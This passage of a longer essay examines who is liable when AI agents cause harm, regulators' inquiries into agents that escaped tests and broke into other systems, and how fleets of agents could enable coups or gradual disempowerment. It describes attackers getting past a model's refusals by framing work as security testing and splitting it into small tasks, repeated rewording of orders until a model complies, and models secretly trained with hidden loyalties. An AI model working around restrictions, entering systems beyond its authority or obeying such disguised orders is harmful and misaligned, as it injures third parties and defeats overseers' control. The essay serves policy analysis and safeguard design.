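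Now suppose the agent finds a rival's password, logs in to the rival's account and cancels its bookings to win the freight. Nobody authorised this, and the rival didn't think anyone had. If a human employee did it, the rival could at least sue the employee, but the agent has no money and can't be a defendant.

Hadfield and Koh explain why existing rules fit such cases badly. Agency law normally limits an employer's liability to acts within the agent's authority, but an instruction such as "go make $1 million" sets almost no limits. The law also seldom holds people liable for things they could not have foreseen or prevented, and even strict product liability makes exceptions for unforeseeable behaviour by users. The carrier could claim that it did not expect its agent to steal a password, and the supplier that it did not expect anyone to give the agent such a vague instruction with so little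 supervision.

I think the foreseeability problem is real but may shrink. 

Courts usually ask whether a company could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not every detail of how it came about. AI companies have published several accounts of agents that worked around restrictions, so a carrier that gives an agent wide access in 2027 will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm than one that did so in 2024. The rival would still have to prove that the carrier or the supplier had been careless, for example by leaving the agent free to log in to any website.

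The new European directive would not help the rival much. According to Inside Privacy, it covers physical injury, psychological harm and property damage, but not purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be strictly liable for harm to people, while JPMorgan leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the client. The contract therefore matters a great deal for financial losses, but the bank usually writes it, and the rival had no contract with anyone.

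### What the regulators are investigating

Regulators can demand evidence that someone like Ruiz might never know to ask for. In August 2026, the European Commission used its new powers under the AI Act to send information requests to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In October, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems.

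Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. But the Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during tests. The Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during their internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act covers such research.

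The product liability directive may have a similar gap, because it covers products that a company has put on the market or into service, which excludes a model in an internal test. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new liability rules, and one Green member wants them to cover testing and development. A leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act is enough and that parts of it are not yet in force. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. That may be a good idea, but it also means that a large company is helping to write the rules it will have to follow.

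The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no AI Act to enforce, so it is using its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) describes 50-page demands to Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The agency has also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models.

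The organisations whose systems the agents entered cannot claim compensation through either inquiry, and an EU fine would not go to them. But any findings the regulators publish could help victims prove their own cases.

### Registration, insurance, strict liability and personhood

Hadfield and Koh discuss a rule requiring every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company that answers for everything the agent does. Societies have long registered people and firms. The Qin state in China imposed surnames as early as the fourth century BC, partly to collect taxes, and an American firm has to register with a state before it can sue in that state's courts. If an agent cancelled a rival company's bookings, the rival could use the register to find out whose agent it was.

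The main objection is that the registered owner would have to answer for acts it could neither foresee nor prevent. Copying also makes it unclear what to register. If one of 400 identical agents breaks a contract, should the breach be recorded against that copy, all 400, or the firm that deployed them? Recording it against one copy achieves nothing if the firm can delete that copy and start another. The record would have to cover the deployer, and probably the model version too.

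Compulsory insurance can compensate victims when the firm at fault is too poor to pay, if the minimum cover is high enough. If the law had required Ruiz's carrier to hold $5 million of cover instead of $750,000, she would have received her full $4 million. An insurer that can see the carrier's maintenance records could also charge a lower premium when repairs are prompt, which would give even a poor firm a reason to be careful.

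Insurance works best when accidents are independent, but accidents in a fleet may not be. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 trucks, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $4 million crash in a year. It expects ten crashes, costing $40 million, and collects $50 million in premiums. If all the trucks run on the same software and a bad update causes 100 crashes in one night, the insurer owes $400 million, or eight years of premiums. Insurers can limit this risk by covering trucks from several suppliers, if the market has that many. They also have little data for setting prices. American trucks are involved in a fatal crash about once every 60 million miles, and Aurora's trucks had driven fewer than half a million miles without a driver by June 2026.

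If whoever supplies or deploys an agent were strictly liable for the harm it does, victims wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless. But it is hard to choose who should pay when both the supplier and the deployer, such as a trucking carrier, can reduce the risk. A carrier has less reason to repair its brakes if the supplier pays for everything, but making the carrier pay for everything would include harm caused by updates it can't refuse. The law could make both liable to the victim and let them settle the shares between themselves. The supplier would then want to inspect its customers' workshops, and might turn away small carriers that are costly to inspect. This would give it even more say over how carriers run their trucks.

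Legal personhood would let an agent own assets and be sued in its own name, as a corporation can. A victim wouldn't have to prove which human had been careless. Hadfield and Koh note that the agent would need assets that a court could seize. Deployers have an incentive to keep those assets small, and an agent with $10,000 in its account can do $10 million of damage, just as the New York taxi companies could do far more harm than their insurance covered. A law could require each agent to hold $10 million, but few small firms could then afford to use one. If the law accepted an insurance policy instead, the insurance would protect the victim, and personhood would add little beyond letting the victim name the agent as the defendant.

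## What could one controller of many agents do with them?

Suppose 10,000 driverless trucks bring a country most of its food, and one person at the software supplier can stop them all. That person could demand almost anything by threatening to empty the shops. A human driver would have to persuade thousands of colleagues to strike to make the same threat, and somebody would tell the newspapers well before the first truck stopped.

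None of the trucks in this example malfunctions. They do what their controller tells them, as they would on any other day.

### Why large abuses have needed many people

The fear about large fleets of agents is that a few people could use them to commit abuses of power that used to take thousands of people. Large abuses of power take a lot of work, which until now has required many people to cooperate, and some of them refuse, leak or desert. Agents could do that work instead, and if they obey whoever controls them, hardly anyone involved would be able to refuse.

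In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and still relied on well over 100,000 informers to watch some 16 million people. During the coup attempt in Moscow in August 1991, members of elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

If each person needed to carry out an illegal order has a 1% chance of refusing or telling the press, whatever the others do, then the chance that at least one of them does so rises with the number of people needed.

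| People needed | Chance that nobody refuses or leaks |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 1 in 23,000 |
| 100 | 37% |
| 10 | 90% |

If agents do nine-tenths of the work, the plotters' chance of keeping everyone's cooperation rises from almost zero to more than one in three. The need for human cooperation therefore constrains them less long before agents can do all the work.

Real people don't decide independently. Plotters choose helpers they trust, and soldiers who see their comrades obey tend to obey too. The Khmer Rouge found enough people to kill about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. People also refuse good orders. In the 1950s many officials in the American South resisted court orders to desegregate schools, which obedient agents would have carried out. The need for people's cooperation is therefore an unreliable check on those who give orders, though it has sometimes been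 the only check left.

### With a plot and without one

In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar applied this reasoning to coups. They argued that a small group could seize a state by using AI to replace the soldiers and officials whose support it would once have needed. They were particularly worried about AI systems that are loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and advanced systems that only a few people can use.

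80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a profile from a careers-advice organisation, describes how a plotter might get control of an automated army. Its makers might have built it to obey a head of state instead of the law, someone might have secretly trained it to serve a hidden master, or the plotter might hack it. The force need not be large, since a few battalions have sometimes taken a country after persuading the rest of the army to stay out of the way. But coups almost never happen in mature democracies, so the argument depends on automation changing a fairly reassuring record. (Hadshar also wrote the profile, so it is not an independent check on the report about coups.)

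The profile also covers ways of gaining power without an army. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. A group that could do work on that scale with agents might become rich enough to ignore governments or buy influence over them. It could also make it harder for everyone else to understand what was happening. In the profile's invented scenario, an AI company called Apex gains influence without seizing power, because its systems both draft and evaluate most of the government's proposals, and each proposal slightly favours the company. Sharp and colleagues describe a cruder method, a well-funded group using a swarm of agents to overwhelm a public consultation.

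This version requires one group to get far ahead and stay there. No company today earns as much as 1% of the world's income. If one did, and grew by 50% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would earn half the world's income after about 12 years. Few companies have ever grown that fast for that long, and governments would have those 12 years to tax it or break it up. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that rivals might catch up, but worries that AI could speed up its own development so much that they don't. This version depends mostly on that possibility. Close competition among public models does not rule out such a lead, because it would first appear in the models a company keeps for itself.

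In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose their influence even if nobody sets out to take it. They argue that governments and markets serve people fairly well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because both depend on people to do the work. A government needs healthy, educated workers to pay taxes, and it can't treat its soldiers or their families too badly.

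Suppose AI takes over most of this work. Each firm replaces staff because its rivals would otherwise undercut it, and each army automates because its enemies have. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies loses little if its citizens are badly educated or ill. Elections continue, but ministers ask AI systems what the law is and how to change it. Citizens who dislike the result cannot strike, because AI does their work. They can still protest, but the police may have predicted where they will gather.

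Kulveit and colleagues argue that a political remedy, such as taxing AI companies to give everyone an income, would only move the problem, because citizens would then depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them for its revenue.

The best evidence for these gradual scenarios comes from states that depend on oil revenue. Their governments need less from taxpayers and often listen to them less. But Norway had long been a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remains one. Politicians also court pensioners eagerly, even though pensioners do little paid work. Neither example settles the matter, because these governments still need human officials and police. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, argues that they also assume uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stalled when AI could do half of all jobs, the people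 doing the other half could still strike.

| Account | What has to be true | What it doesn't need |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | Machines supply much of a country's armed force; they obey a person even against the law; nobody else stops them | A dominant company |
| Extreme power concentration | A small group gets far ahead in AI, stays there, and can turn its lead into political power | An army |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI replaces people in most work, including government; institutions serve people largely because they need them | A plot, or concentrated control |

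The last row matters for policy because, although breaking up the largest fleets would make the first two outcomes less likely, 500 firms in fierce competition might replace people faster than five that face little competition.

### Rivals, police, courts and refusals

A controller who misuses a fleet will usually face other fleets. If a company used its agents to spread lies about a competitor, the competitor's agents could find and answer them. This protection depends on the fleets being actually independent. If both companies rent their agents from the same supplier, neither fleet protects against the supplier. In the Apex scenario, all the government council's AI systems are built on Apex's technology, and less advanced models can't detect the bias.

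States also have more force than companies do, and they can cut off the electricity to a data centre, which is large, can't be moved and uses a great deal of power. If the supplier in the opening example held a country's food to ransom, the police could arrive within the hour. They might not be able to restart the trucks, but few people would make a threat they expected to end in prison. State force is therefore a good safeguard against a rogue company, but it doesn't help when the controller is the government, which commands the police. 80,000 Hours recognises that giving officials more power over AI companies makes a takeover by a company harder but a takeover by an official easier.

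Courts can rule against governments, but they have no forces of their own to enforce their rulings. A ruling works because most losers obey it and officials enforce it against those who don't. If AI agents did the enforcing and took orders from the person who lost the case, that person could ignore the ruling. The power of courts therefore depends heavily on who can instruct the police's agents, and on whether any of the police are still human.

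The remaining objection is that developers can train models to refuse illegal orders. This could be more dependable than any human army has been, because every copy of a model gets the same training, so one decision by a developer could make an entire fleet refuse. But the same uniformity means that if one copy obeys, the rest probably will too. If 1,000 people each have an independent 1% chance of refusing, at least one almost certainly will. If 1,000 copies respond identically, the chance that any refuses is still 1%.

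A plotter can also keep rewording an order until a model obeys. Suppose a model refuses 98% of the possible wordings of an abusive order. A plotter who tries 100 of them has an 87% chance of finding one that works. A general who asked 100 colonels to join a coup would probably be reported and arrested long before asking them all. The plotter could also be caught if someone read the failed requests. A supplier can read them if the model runs on its computers, but nobody outside can if the plotter runs an open-weight model. The plotter may also be able to train that model not to refuse.

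### The owner, the insider and the thief

An abusive order can come from someone entitled to give orders, an employee who exceeds their authority, or an outsider who has broken in. Passwords don't stop a president from turning an automated army on voters, because the president is authorised to command it. An employee such as an engineer could secretly train a model to favour one politician, but colleagues might catch the change if the company requires someone else to review it. Ordinary computer security helps against outsiders, as do limits on what a single stolen password can do.

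The clearest public evidence of misuse is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which describes an operation the company detected among its own customers in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic believes with high confidence was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. AI did 80–90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attempted break-in, or about 120 to 180 across all the targets.

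Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work. The attackers got around this by presenting the work as legitimate security testing and dividing it into small tasks that each looked innocent. People can be tricked the same way, but an employee might notice the odd hours, ask a colleague or read about the break-in later. An agent that sees only one small task is far less likely to work out what that task is part of.

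If agents do 80–90% of the work, the same staff can in principle attempt five to ten times as many operations. This differs slightly from the lost-cooperation argument, because an intelligence service already has plenty of staff willing to spy. Later cases fit that argument better. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that individuals were running campaigns against many victims, work that would have required several skilled people a year earlier. AI agents did nearly all the work when one criminal group broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In a separate study of 832 accounts it had banned for misuse in cybersecurity, Anthropic found that the most dangerous users now stood out for how they coordinated AI rather than for their technical skill.

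The 2026 report also describes surveillance systems that people built with Claude to identify and monitor dissidents. East Germany needed a large network of informers for that kind of work.

Some attackers were thieves in the sense used here. They stole a company's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The company was officially the deployer, but the attackers were giving the orders. Concentration matters to thieves as well, because one successful attack can reach many customers. The break-in at the software company reached 200, and an intruder who got into the supplier of a country's driverless trucks might reach every truck.

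These accounts are limited because Anthropic chose its most striking cases, can see only what people do with its own models, and sells AI for cyber defence. It also reported that Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so the headline figures overstate what the agents could do. But the attackers in the 2026 cyber cases used models weaker than Anthropic's best.

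In the 2025 case, the supplier noticed suspicious activity without a tip from an accomplice, spent ten days working out what had happened, banned the accounts and warned the victims. A supplier with many customers can therefore replace part of the check that human accomplices used to provide. This works only while the supplier is honest and the agents run on its computers.

### Armies that want a single commander

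Concentrated control of agents may come about in business without anyone planning it, but armies want it because units that follow different orders get one another killed. In September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the American military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a later memo that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating under a single four-star officer.

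*U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is to have "service-like authorities". The American army, navy and other services mostly recruit, train and buy equipment, while separate commands direct the fighting. The new command would do some of both, as Special Operations Command already does. One organisation would then be the deployer of many machines and also have a large say in which suppliers they came from.

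Other parts of the plan spread control out. Hegseth wants to move decisions and money closer to frontline units, and each service will set up its own part of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). Setting up such a command also requires a law from Congress. But according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate the powers already available if Congress doesn't pass one, so Congress may be a weaker check than the requirement suggests.

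Many military drones still have human operators, and whether this continues matters more than how the military is organised. An illegal order to use 10,000 drones requires 10,000 people to obey if each drone has its own operator, but only 100 if each operator directs 100 drones. If each operator has a 1% chance of refusing, as assumed earlier, the chance that everyone obeys rises from practically zero to 37%. American soldiers swear to support the Constitution and have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders. None of the milestones Vincent lists, which include robotics careers, purchasing powers and the choice of a commander, concerns what a machine should do with an unlawful order.

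Keeping an operator for every drone would be expensive and slow, and an enemy might not do it. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of competition between states to push people out of military decisions even if nobody wants that.

### Five controllers or 500?

Would a country be safer with a few controllers or with many? Suppose each controller has a 1% chance of misusing its agents in a given year, independently of the others, and all control equal shares of the country's agents. With five controllers, the chance that at least one misuses its fleet is

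1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

Suppose each controller has an independent 1% chance per year of misusing all its agents. The chance that at least one does so in a year is 4.9% with five controllers and 99.3% with 500. But each of the five has 20% of the agents, while each of the 500 has only 0.2%, so the average share of agents misused in a year is 1% in both cases.

The answer depends on whether harm grows faster than the number of agents misused. The table gives the average yearly harm, on a scale where misusing every agent in the country counts as 100.

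| How harm grows with the share misused | 5 controllers | 500 controllers |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 1 | 1 |
| With its square | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| With its square root | 2.2 | 22 |

If the harm a controller could do grows with the square of the number of agents it controls, splitting a fixed number of agents equally among 500 controllers instead of five cuts the total potential harm by a factor of 100. If harm grows with the square root instead, the same split increases the total tenfold.

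Coups belong near the squared row. Someone with 0.2% of a country's agents can't take over the country, because the other 99.8% would be used to stop them. If a coup takes 10% of the agents, any one of the five controllers could attempt it, but if there were 500 controllers, 50 would have to act together. Biological weapons belong near the square-root row. A few agents might be enough to help someone make a dangerous virus, and a thousand more would add little. 80,000 Hours accepts that concentrating AI would reduce this kind of risk, along with the pressure on developers to neglect safety in order to keep up with rivals.

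The 1% risk is invented, and the real risk may differ between the two groups. Inspectors can watch five organisations far more closely than 500. For the chance of any misuse among 500 controllers to fall to 4.9%, each one's yearly risk would have to be a hundred times lower, at 0.01%. But a larger fleet is also more tempting to misuse. If controlling a fifth of the country's agents raised each of the five controllers' risk to 3%, the chance of at least one misusing them would be 14%.

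The calculation also assumes that the 500 are independent. If they all rent from two equal suppliers, and each supplier also has a 1% chance each year of misusing its control, there is a 2% chance each year that somebody misuses at least half of the country's agents. Small abuses remain almost certain, so the country has the disadvantages of many controllers as well as many of the disadvantages of having few. The software suppliers described in earlier sections are pushing industries towards this position.

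The right number of controllers depends on the kind of agent. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best AI widely where that is safe and, where it isn't, giving access to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. By that reasoning, a government might allow only a few closely watched controllers for agents with advanced biological skills, but want as many independent controllers as possible for agents that guard buildings or write news summaries. Police and military agents are a harder case, since a state can't have 500 rival armies. For them, the number of people who must agree to an order matters more than the number of controllers.

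### Making grave orders harder to give

Requiring several people's approval restores some of the lost check. Suppose three officials must all approve any order to use force against a crowd, and each decides independently. Suppose also that each would approve an abusive order 10% of the time and wrongly block a proper one 5% of the time.

| Rule | Abusive orders that pass | Proper orders blocked |
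|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 10% | 5% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 14% |
| Any two of three must agree | 2.8% | 0.7% |

The two-of-three rule makes both kinds of mistake less common. But if the person giving the order also appoints all three officials, their decisions are hardly independent, and the rule may work little better than requiring one signature. It would be safer if different bodies appointed the officials and the person giving the order could not dismiss them.

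In the espionage case, the attackers divided the work into small pieces, so Claude never received a single grave order that a rule could have caught. A president could similarly ask one group of agents for a list of names, another for addresses and a third for a bus timetable. To catch this, someone would need a record of the orders and would have to look at them together.

A tamper-proof log provides that record. Each entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it, so anyone who changes an old entry also has to change every later one. If an outside body holds a copy, the change will show. Logs work well against insiders and thieves, who need to avoid getting caught. They do much less against a ruler who expects a coup to succeed, because afterwards there may be no court left to read them. A log also can't show orders sent by another route.

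Developers could also train agents to obey the law before they obey their controller, one of the measures on 80,000 Hours' list. This addresses the lost-cooperation argument most directly, because the agents doing the work could refuse illegal orders. It suits coups fairly well, since they are nearly always illegal, but works badly where the law is in dispute. If a president declares an emergency and half of the country's judges call it unlawful, it is unclear what the agents should do, and stopping work might help one side as much as obeying would. In a dictatorship, monitoring dissidents may be legal, so agents trained this way could still do it.

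Somebody also has to verify the agents' training. A supplier that can teach agents to follow the law can also teach them to make an exception for the supplier's owner. 80,000 Hours recommends auditing models for secret loyalties but concedes that these might be hard to find even with rigorous testing. An audit would be more trustworthy if the auditors didn't depend on the supplier. Stronger protection for employees who report what they have seen would also help, because when agents do most of the work, the few remaining employees are the only people who can leak.

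Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* in THE Journal, a technology publication. It requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027.

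These rules suit an agent that goes too far on its own. They would help less against an abusive human controller, because an agent that puts human control first may also obey that person. The rule on failing a task could help if the rules it refers to include the law. The rule on shutdown is easier to defend, since stopping by mistake will usually do less damage than acting by mistake.

The supplier that threatens to stop a country's food trucks is an exception to that last point. Requiring three signatures for a fleet-wide stop would make the threat harder to carry out, but it would also delay a stop when a bad update was causing crashes. A better rule might let one person stop the trucks at once but require an independent body's consent to keep them stopped for more than a few hours. That body would need the technical means to restart the trucks, which a supplier would be reluctant to hand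 over and a thief would want to steal.

These safeguards would do little against gradual disempowerment, because it involves no grave order to approve or illegal act to refuse. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, for example through the share of major company decisions made mostly by AI. They also suggest limiting AI's influence and strengthening people's control over institutions, but they acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. A government could reserve some jobs for people, such as judge or police officer, even after machines could do them more cheaply. It would have to keep paying those people while its rivals did not, and the benefit might not be visible until one of them refused an order.
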